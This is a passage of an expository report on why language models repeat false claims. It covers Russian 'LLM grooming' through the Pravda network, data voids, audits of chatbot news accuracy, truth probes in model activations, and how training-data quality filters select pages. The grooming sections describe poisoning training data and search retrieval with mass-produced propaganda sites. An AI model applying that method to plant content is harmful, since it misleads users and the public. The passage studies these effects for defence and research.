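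Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* describes an audit covering 38 countries, in which researchers asked GPT-5.5 about each country's politics in English and in the country's own language. The less open a country's media, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable to those in power than the English one. Answers in two languages can differ for other reasons, so the conclusion that training text is the cause also depends on the pretraining experiments. The audit's result fits what Krestnikov found about frequency and coherent errors, since a government that controls the press can make one version of events both common and consistent in the local language.

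Some sites appear to be written mainly for machines. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, uses the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false stories to influence language models. Its *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* describes the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Russian sites that publishes more than 3 million articles a year. The sites were so awkward for human readers that the group suspected they had another purpose. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked Russian plans, which included reference websites designed to end up in AI training datasets.

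The plans are evidence of intent, but they don't establish that the articles changed what any model learned. The number of articles a network publishes is also a poor guide to how many a model trains on, because Common Crawl prioritizes well-linked sites and developers remove many near-identical copies.

Audits have produced very different figures for how often chatbots draw on the Pravda network. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims in more than 33% of cases and that seven cited its articles directly, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*. But when the German broadcaster NDR put 30 questions to chatbots, they cited the network only twice, according to Centrum.cz.

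A much larger study also found little sign of the Pravda network. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of their English answers and 4.0% of their Latvian answers. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were still generally factual. The researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, because citations of these sources did not increase before the election.

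The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement between audits. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately examined "data voids", which are topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers on these topics. A search on an obscure topic may find only the propaganda, while a search about a national election finds plenty of other reporting. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, point out that data voids can also affect training, since a corpus may contain only the false version of a story.

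Retrieval and training also need different remedies. A planted page can influence live search as soon as a search engine finds it, but it can influence training only if it gets into a later training collection. Deleting a site from the training text does not stop an assistant from retrieving it. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude, which could keep them out of search results but would not remove anything a model had already learned. An auditor can tell which remedy a false answer needs by asking the question again with search switched off. If the model still gives the false answer, the cause is its training.

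## How well language models check claims

In June 2026 Russian forces shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and Kremlin-aligned outlets falsely reported that Ukraine had done it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in July in which researchers asked several chatbots with web search why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. All of them answered that the question rested on a false premise.

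The experiment didn't include models without search, but their answers are fairly predictable if their training ended before June. A base model would most likely continue a "why" question with a reason or another question. An assistant answering from memory might reply that it has no record of such an attack, which is sensible but doesn't settle who shelled the monastery. The table compares the three systems on the five steps of fact-checking.

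| Step | Base model | Assistant, from memory | Assistant with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the claim | No, it continues the wording it receives | Often, and it can point out a false assumption | Often |
| Find evidence | No | No, it has only what its parameters store | Yes |
| Judge the sources | No | No, it cannot trace an answer to the pages behind it | Sometimes |
| Check the date | No | Partly, if the developer supplies today's date | Usually possible, because many pages carry dates |
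| Give a verdict with reasons | Only if the prompt sets up a verdict | Yes, but readers cannot check where the reasons came from | Yes, with links that may not support it |

A base model can label statements as true or false if the prompt contains labelled examples, but Wen and colleagues found that the model's labels were unstable from one checkpoint to the next.

### Facts answered from memory

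How much can an assistant contribute without looking anything up? Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests this with questions on business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a hallucination rate, which leaves out the right answers:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + unanswered)

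The published scores are enough to estimate how often a model was right, wrong or neither, assuming partial answers count as zero in the net score. The last row uses Artificial Analysis' figures for April 2026, which are for an older and easier set of questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
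| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), older questions | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current test, but it gives almost five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, which makes Carbon more useful for checking claims. However, caution can also reduce the number of correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly, since it isn't among the top three on net score.

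Models' memory has improved quickly. The best net score rose from 33 in April to 54 on the current version, even though its makers had removed questions that most models could already answer.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA, which had some wrong answer keys and many near-repeats. When the test launched in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, an F1 of 55.6. F1 combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions, so it doesn't show how often a model abstained. Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever abstained when Kalai and colleagues ran it on the original SimpleQA.

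Test makers prefer hard questions, so none of these percentages is an error rate for everyday ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for instance, uses questions that interest many users and have answers in Wikipedia, but it includes only those that were hard for models.

### Whether models can tell when they are right

A model without search could still help check claims if its confidence showed which answers to trust. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was true. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "True".

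P(True) was informative on a wide range of tasks, and more so in larger models. It improved when the model saw several of its own attempts at a question before judging one of them. The team also trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, the probability that they would answer a question correctly, which is called P(IK), short for "I know". These estimates partly carried over to new kinds of questions but were less well calibrated there. They rose, as they should, when the input included a relevant document.

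However, a model gets no new evidence by rechecking its own answer. If it learned a myth from thousands of pages, it may give the myth a high P(True) for the same reason it gave the myth as an answer.

Post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable, as the near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues counted show. Kadavath and colleagues had also found poor calibration in a model trained on human preferences, but a single adjustment to how sharply its probabilities were concentrated corrected most of it. This suggests that preference training preserves the information about which claims are likely to be true but makes the model's stated probabilities too extreme.

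Gemini 4 Carbon's results support the same conclusion. Excluding partial and missing answers, about 93% of its answers were right. Declining questions at random would not have raised that percentage, and no model on the test comes close to being able to answer nearly every question correctly, so it must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

### Signals of truth inside the model

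Other researchers have looked for truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark gave Llama models plain statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", half of them false. In the larger models, the activations for true and false statements formed two groups that a flat boundary could separate. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction, then scores a new statement by how far its activation lies along that direction. Probes trained on one subject often worked on others. When the researchers added the direction to the model's activations, the model tended to treat false statements as true, so it evidently uses this signal.

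Marks and Tegmark needed labelled statements, but Burns and colleagues managed without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training makes the following as small as possible:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

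The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to answer wrongly.

But any property that one version has and the other lacks would satisfy that formula as well as truth would. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant words at random to the examples, and the probes often learned to detect those words. When the text included a character's opinion, the probes could detect the opinion instead of the right answer.

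Probes can also fail when a statement is rephrased. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), found that probes trained on ordinary statements did badly on the same statements with "not" added. Marks and Tegmark got better results by training on statements together with their negations. They also showed that their signal measured more than how probable a sentence is as text. But they concede that their statements, which were simple and uncontroversial, can't separate what is true from what is commonly believed.

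Myths would make a better test, because popular belief about them differs from the truth. Suppose a model was trained mostly on pages that assert "one dog year equals seven human years." If a probe of that model rejected the claim, that would be good evidence that the probe detects something beyond popular belief. Even then, it would be detecting what the model had learned from its training text, and the model learned nothing about the monastery from that text.

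### Checking claims with and without search

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 models dating from July 2024 to March 2025 on more than 6,000 claims already rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The models could choose any of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or "Not Enough Information". The researchers scored them by macro F1, which rewards both finding the claims that deserve a label and applying the label only to those claims, and averages the results over the six labels. A perfect score is 1, and picking labels at random would give about 0.17 at best.

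When answering from memory, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering did little better. Those that improved gained 0.06 on average, and one Gemini model lost 0.03. The scoring is strict, because rating a "False" claim "Mostly False" counts as fully wrong. In earlier work that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy when it only had to separate true claims from false ones.

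Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35. The two Gemini models with search did worse than their counterparts without it, and they hardly ever cited a page. The GPT models gained partly because 44–46% of their answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. In those cases the model had found a professional's verdict, which is useful to a reader but is little evidence of whether the model could have checked the claim itself.

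The same problem affects the study's most striking result. GPT-4o scored 0.90 when given summaries of fact-checking articles, and the researchers conclude that models can map good evidence to the right label. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three in 96% of searches. To score well, a model mostly had to recognise the matching summary and copy its label. Removing the verdicts would have tested the conclusion much better.

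Many claims can't be judged without looking something up. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025) collected 75 datasets for training and testing misinformation detectors. Eight experts read 1,230 claims from 29 of the datasets and sorted each claim by whether a system could settle it from the text alone, with a web search, or not at all. Each expert found that at least half could not be judged without retrieved evidence. For example, no one can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator it refers to. A detector that scores well on such claims from the text alone may have learned a shortcut. In one dataset, nearly every tweet that mentioned a politician other than Trump was labeled "false".

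Thibault and colleagues ran an early-2024 version of GPT-4 on 24 datasets with and without search. Search raised the F1 score on 14 datasets and lowered it on 10, and the averages were almost equal, at 64.6% with search and 65.0% without. Some of the claims and their verdicts were probably in GPT-4's training text, which would have helped the version without search.

Some valid answers are also counted as wrong. Given the claim "Vietnam is a place", the system objected that Vietnam is a country, and its answer was marked wrong. Two experts reviewed 100 answers about PolitiFact claims that the version with search had supposedly gotten wrong. They agreed that the reasoning was valid in 55 and invalid in 30. Low scores on such datasets therefore overstate how often models judge badly, and the same may be true of DeVerna and colleagues' scores.

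### Audits of answers about news

Audits of news answers are closer to ordinary use because they test finished assistants. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW (2025).

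NewsGuard's regular audits instead use false claims that are spreading online. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots it tested repeated 18% of these claims in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Between those audits, developers gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that both changes improved some answers and spread falsehoods in others. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives the next figure, for January 2026. The NPR experiment, made with NewsGuard, asked two questions about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers the widest range of subjects, from elections to consumer advice.

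| Audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | About 3,000 answers from 4 assistants | 20% had major accuracy problems |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 chatbots on 10 false claims | They repeated the claim more than 28% of the time |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 chatbots on 30 questions | About a quarter of answers did not clearly debunk the story |
| Forum AI, 2026 | 12,542 answers from 4 chatbots | About 30% had at least one factual error |

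The rates are similar but measure different things. NewsGuard and NPR chose questions that chatbots were likely to get wrong, and Google objected that the queries in the NPR experiment are rare in normal use. Forum AI counted any verifiable error, such as a stock price off by a few dollars. The broadcasters' study is better known for a different rate, the 45% of answers that had a significant issue of any kind. The most common kind was poor sourcing, at 31%, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

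Forum AI found errors in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The company's own AI judges marked the answers and agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time, so these figures could be noticeably too high or too low. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of all answers about elections contained an error.

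Language models do better on settled questions. Fact-checkers at Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions about British civic life and simple facts every day for ten weeks. They report in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that no chatbot repeated the main misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. The most common weaknesses were giving old figures as current and treating rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

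Links don't guarantee that an answer matches its sources. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split 7,491 of the summaries above Google's search results into 98,020 separate claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the pages cited for it. The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. For 4.1% of all claims, the pages contradicted the claim or disagreed with one another, and for the other 7.0% they didn't mention it. These figures measure faithfulness to the cited pages rather than truth, since an unsupported claim may be right and a supported one may repeat a page's mistake. They also found that more credible sources did not make the summaries noticeably more faithful. Similarly, in Forum AI's audit, Claude had the best sources but the second-highest error rate.

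Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) describes an experiment by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal who spent a month asking seven chatbots for the day's news. Of the 839 links he received, 311 led to an actual article, and only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary.

### When the search finds the wrong pages

Search gives an assistant evidence newer than its training data and gives the reader sources to inspect. In the NPR experiment, chatbots failed completely less often than ordinary search, which counted as a complete failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. ChatGPT also helped judge sources. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

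How well a language model checks a claim depends heavily on whether anyone has already published a correction. From February 2026, Full Fact asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them, then asked again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, but the error rate can't be calculated without the number of questions. Three of the models said that a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window was genuine, and all three corrected their answers after the article appeared. Grok and one Gemini model also debunked a fake image of burning ambulances by citing Full Fact's work.

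Publishing a fact-check didn't always correct the models' answers. Two Gemini models continued to present a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor. Google replied that the trial had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that its consumer site consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI made a similar objection about ChatGPT. So the trial shows that a published fact-check can change an answer, but it is weaker evidence of how often today's apps give wrong answers.

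Bad sources can also do harm when good ones exist. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. This is only a correlation, and limited independent coverage of some stories may have caused both the citations and the failures. In a working paper summarised by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, much as GDI found for data voids.

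In the hardest cases, the false source looks like a reliable one. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. In its answer to the researchers, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in *Le Point* and described the magazine's supposed findings. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A fact-checker could have asked *Le Point* and learned that it had never published the story.

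## How filters choose web pages and when filtering improves accuracy

Developers can't phone the publishers of 200 billion web pages to check their claims, as a fact-checker might, so they filter the text with software that examines only the page itself. Some filters are rules written by people, and others are classifiers trained on examples.

### Rules

A rule measures something about a page and compares it with a threshold. The table lists some common rules, most of them from the survey by Xu and colleagues.

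| What the rule measures | A page stays if | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it has 50 to 100,000 words | Gopher |
| Word length | its words average 3 to 10 characters | Gopher |
| Repetition | no more than 30% of its lines are duplicates | Gopher |
| Common words | "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" appear at least twice in total | DCLM-Baseline |
| Punctuation | more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation | FineWeb |
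| Banned words | it has no word from a fixed list | C4 |

To set FineWeb's thresholds, Penedo and colleagues compared a better and a worse version of the same 2013 snapshot on more than 50 measures, such as average line length. They drew 16 possible rules from the differences, tested them by training models on 28 billion tokens, and kept the three that raised test scores most. One is the punctuation rule in the table. The other two remove pages where at least 10% of the characters are in duplicated lines, or where at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

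FineWeb omits an older rule from C4 that deletes every line that doesn't end in punctuation. The rule improved HellaSwag scores more than any other single C4 rule, but it also removed about 30% of all tokens.

Rules take little compute to run, and anyone can see why a page failed. But counting full stops doesn't show whether the sentences are true.

### Classifiers

A quality classifier gives each page a score, and the developer keeps the pages above a cut-off. The meaning of the score depends on the examples the classifier learned from.

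For DCLM-Baseline, Li and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that works with words and pairs of neighbouring words, on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were random web pages that had passed the rule-based filters. The score estimates how likely a page is to belong to the first half, so pages worded like helpful answers score well. Reddit users' votes decide which posts are high-scoring, so a clear but wrong explanation can become a positive example.

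FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, uses a different score. Penedo and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value at the grade-school and middle-school level. Rating all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to predict Llama's ratings. Scoring FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens with that model still took 6,000 hours on a high-end processor. They rounded the scores and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

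Llama was instructed to award the points one at a time. A page gets the first point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. It can get the second even if it is disorganised. The third requires a coherent text that introduces ideas relevant to school curricula. The fourth is for a page that resembles a textbook chapter, perhaps with exercises and solutions, and the fifth is for an outstanding lesson that is easy to follow. None of the points depends on the information being true, though Llama may have marked down some obvious errors anyway.

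(Developers also use classifiers to remove toxic text, which mainly concerns a model's behaviour rather than its accuracy.)

### Quality and truth

People who write about training data often treat factual accuracy as part of data quality. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), for example, lists factual inaccuracies alongside grammatical errors and inconsistent formatting as kinds of low-quality data. A filter can detect bad grammar from the text of a page alone, but it usually can't detect a false statement that way.

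Xu and colleagues instead define a document as high-quality for a training run if using some of the training budget on it improves the model on the developer's chosen objective. A page with a false claim can meet this definition if the model learns enough from the rest of the page.

Two invented pages show how the filters can go wrong. The first is an article called "How Old Is Your Dog?" It explains in 300 well-written words that one dog year equals seven human years, works out that a four-year-old dog is 28, and ends with three exercises and their answers. It has two short headings and ten longer paragraphs that end in full stops. The second page is a forum post by someone who has just been to the vet:

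> vet says forget the x7 thing  
> first yr is more like 15  
> 2nd yr adds about 9  
> then its about 5 a yr  
> big dogs age faster tho

The post gives a common veterinary rule of thumb, which is much closer to the truth than the article. This is how the two pages do on four of the rules:

| Rule | False article | True post |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 words | 300, passes | 28, fails |
| At least two common words from the list | Dozens, passes | One ("the"), fails |
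| More than 12% of lines end in punctuation | 10 of 12, passes | 0 of 5, fails |
| Under 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters | 2 of 12, passes | 5 of 5, fails |

The owner's post could pass the rules if it were longer and written in full sentences, with the same facts placed between a complaint about the waiting room and a recommendation for dog food. Under the instructions given to Llama, that version would probably score 1 or 2 for educational value because it is disorganised and mostly about other things. The false article would probably score 3 or 4, so FineWeb-Edu's cut-off of 3 would keep it and remove the true post.

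Style can change the score of real pages too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact and add none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the classifier's decision changed for 6–7% of the pages. The score of one page, a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it, rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, so the rewritten review would qualify for FineWeb-Edu.

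Part of the classifier's weakness seems to come from the language model that produced its training ratings. When students rated 100 pages using the same instructions, their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the language model's. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. They also concede that the automatic rewriting must have introduced some inaccuracies.

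*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that classifiers may also remove good text in dialect or colloquial language, along with any facts that appear only in that text.

Still, these scores measure more than writing style. Xu and colleagues report that in a project called QuRating, selecting pages for writing style alone improved test results little compared with selecting at random. Careful writers probably also check their facts more often, so higher-quality pages should also be more accurate on many subjects. The dog pages show that a filter can keep the wrong page, but not how often this happens.

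### What a classifier selects

Developers often assume that a classifier finds web pages that resemble its positive examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested this assumption and found that it is only partly right. (The paper's original title was *The Data-Quality Illusion*.)

An ideal classifier that has learned to separate a good set from ordinary web text gives a document x the score

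s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of drawing that document from the good set and from the web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose that plain explanations make up 4% of the good set and 4% of the web, while exam questions make up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the web. Plain explanations are four times as common in the good set, but they score only 0.50, and exam questions score 0.91. A page scores well by being both plausible as a member of the good set and unusual for the web.

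Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with several good sets. As the filters became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. For most good sets, the models got better at predicting text from the good set at first, then got worse. With the strictest filters, some were worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text. If the selected pages had come to resemble the good set, the models should have become better at predicting it.

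The team then split one good set into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering made models steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring part, which was the least like ordinary web text, and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part also most resembled the test questions, which explains how test accuracy could rise while the models got worse at predicting the good set as a whole.

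They also report that filtered web text can be better for training than the good set itself. In one experiment, a model trained on the good set scored 50.1%, and one trained on web text selected to match that set scored 53.8%. The good set was itself the top fifth of a web collection, as ranked by an earlier classifier, so the result is good evidence that a second, stricter round of filtering can help, but weaker evidence about sets assembled by hand.

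In their last test, they checked whether the classifier's ranking behaves like a ranking by quality. If some text is better to learn from, a model trained on it should predict even the worse text better than a model trained on that worse text does. This mostly held for collections that differed in how many of their documents had scrambled words, but not for collections ranked by the classifier. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the classifier's score captures something closer to style or subject than to quality, and that it is mainly useful for removing bad text.

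The score still doesn't measure whether a page is true. A myth written as a quiz question with an answer could score very well, because that format is unusual for the web and closely resembles a test item.

### How much filtering raises test scores

Li and colleagues compared several filters by applying each one after the same set of rules, then training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens each time. They scored each model by its average on the same 22 tasks they used to compare text extraction tools.

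| Filter after the rules | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Keep the best-linked 20% of pages | 26.1 |
| Ask a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keep pages that a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers predicts well | 29.0 |
| fastText, with OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five as positive examples | 30.2 |

Links from other sites might seem to be a sign of trust, but selecting by links made the model worse.

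The choice of positive examples mattered even more. In models with 7 billion parameters, examples from OpenHermes and Reddit gave a score of 41.0, while examples from Wikipedia gave 35.7. If the benefit came mainly from selecting reliable text, one would expect Wikipedia to do better, because its editors demand sources for claims and Reddit's voters don't. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use for finding good training text. A stricter cut-off helped, with a score of 41.0 for keeping the top tenth of pages and 38.7 for keeping the top fifth.

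They then trained a larger run on DCLM-Baseline with some added code and mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects on which guessing gets 25%. Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much computation. Those two models differ in more than their training text, but DCLM-Baseline also did better in a comparison where Li and colleagues trained both models. After 280 billion tokens, the model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result, because the score rose slightly when the team removed every overlap they could detect.

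Training 1.7-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, the larger test that includes ARC-Easy, from 46% to 57%. ARC tests the kind of school science that the filter looks for. Penedo and colleagues found that the filter increased the share of pages on education, history and politics and reduced the share on business, law, film and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was also worse than the FineWeb model at predicting Reddit posts and general web text. The gain in knowledge may therefore not extend to questions about films, for example.

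These results are evidence that filtering can make a model answer more test questions correctly, but they don't show that the filtered text contains a smaller share of false statements. A model could improve just as much from training on more textbook-like pages and fewer shop listings, even if the filter removed true and false pages at the same rate.

### When filtering raises the share of right answers

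Mohri and colleagues derived a condition that deals with truth directly. Suppose a share p of the training text relevant to a question gives the right answer. A filter keeps a fraction a of that right text and a fraction b of the wrong text. What remains is pa right and (1 − p)b wrong. With r = b/a, the new share of right text is

p / (p + (1 − p)r)

If r is below 1, the filter removes wrong text at a higher rate than right text and the share rises. If r is above 1, the share falls. For the 100 pages about Australia's capital, where p is 0.70, it works like this:

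| The filter keeps | Pages left | r | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70 right, 30 wrong | 1 | 0.70 |
| 80% of right and 40% of wrong pages | 56 right, 12 wrong | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 10% of both | 7 right, 3 wrong | 1 | 0.70 |
| 20% of right and 40% of wrong pages | 14 right, 12 wrong | 2 | 0.54 |

The second and fourth filters keep the same fraction of wrong pages, but the fourth does harm because it removes a larger fraction of the right pages than of the wrong ones. A quality filter might do this if the wrong answer came from polished travel sites and the right one from casual posts.

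A filter reduces the loss on the right answer by −log(p + (1 − p)r). The second filter reduces it by 0.16 nats, while the fourth increases it by 0.26 nats. When p is already close to 1, even a good filter can help only a little. At p = 0.99, halving the number of wrong pages raises the share of right pages only from 0.990 to 0.995.

When most pages are wrong, a modest filter may not be enough. If only 30 of the 100 pages say "Canberra", a filter with r = 0.5 raises the share to 0.46, and "Sydney" is still more common. The right answer's share exceeds half only if r is below p/(1 − p), which is 0.43 here. Filtering for truth would help most with widespread myths, but they also need the most accurate filters.

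The formula rests on an assumption about how models generalise. Mohri and colleagues assume that a large, well-trained model answers a question by something like a weighted vote of its training examples:

P(y | x) = Σᵢ s(x, xᵢ) · [yᵢ = y] / Σⱼ s(x, xⱼ)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and s(x, xᵢ) measures how similar training example i is to the question. The bracket is 1 if that example gives answer y and 0 otherwise. The shares p, a and b therefore depend mostly on text similar to the question. A filter can have an r below 1 for questions about medicine and above 1 for questions about dogs.

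This is a reasonable simplification for common facts, but it ignores the number of pages. The formula gives the same result for seven right pages out of ten as for seventy out of a hundred, although a model learns a fact much better from seventy. It also includes only the total share of wrong text, although coherent errors do more damage to a model's answers than scattered ones. And if a strict filter removes all the right text on a rare subject, a is zero and the model has no text to learn the answer from.

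Mohri and colleagues did not measure r for any real filter. Researchers could measure it by collecting pages that support or contradict a set of known facts, running them through the filter, and counting how many of each kind it keeps. Without these measurements, it's hard to say whether quality filters make training text more truthful, and the answer may well differ by subject.

### Training without a filter

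The same paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, examines whether developers need filters at all. Its title refers to "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which Richard Sutton argues that simple methods that make good use of more computation eventually outperform methods built on human design.

Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it:

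| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Little repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| At least two common words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds duplicate removal and the fastText classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of different sizes on each version and on the full sample, often for many passes over the data. Then they measured the models' average loss on text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written texts. None of these is raw web text, so the test did not obviously favor the unfiltered sample.

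The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with each of the four looser filters than with no filter, and this advantage seemed likely to last however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters, after enough training, had a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models reached that point sooner. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but roughly similar.

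The comparison put the strictest filter at a disadvantage, since 14 million tokens is very little text for a large model. The team therefore tested DCLM-Baseline with 100 million tokens, but the unfiltered sample still produced better results.

To find out how much junk text can be added before a model gets worse, they also added pages with their words in random order. For a model with 330 million parameters, adding scrambled text, even several times as much as the real text, eventually lowered the loss. The scrambled pages came from outside the original sample, so they contained new words in new combinations. A scrambled "The capital of France is Paris" still puts "France" and "Paris" on the same page. Small models did worse with the scrambled text, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that junk text reduces how many facts a model can store.

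Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can use different components for good and bad text, so that the two interfere less. They prove this for a much simpler kind of model, in which each type of text needs its own share of a limited capacity. In that model, bad text does no harm when there is enough capacity for every type.

For a real crawl, "enough training" could take far more computation than any training run so far. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample before unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb, three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten over one of 10 billion. The team used results like these to project how much computation it would take for the full 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool to beat the RefinedWeb version of it. Two methods both gave roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The paper estimates that the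 largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10²⁶, 2,000 times less, and cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

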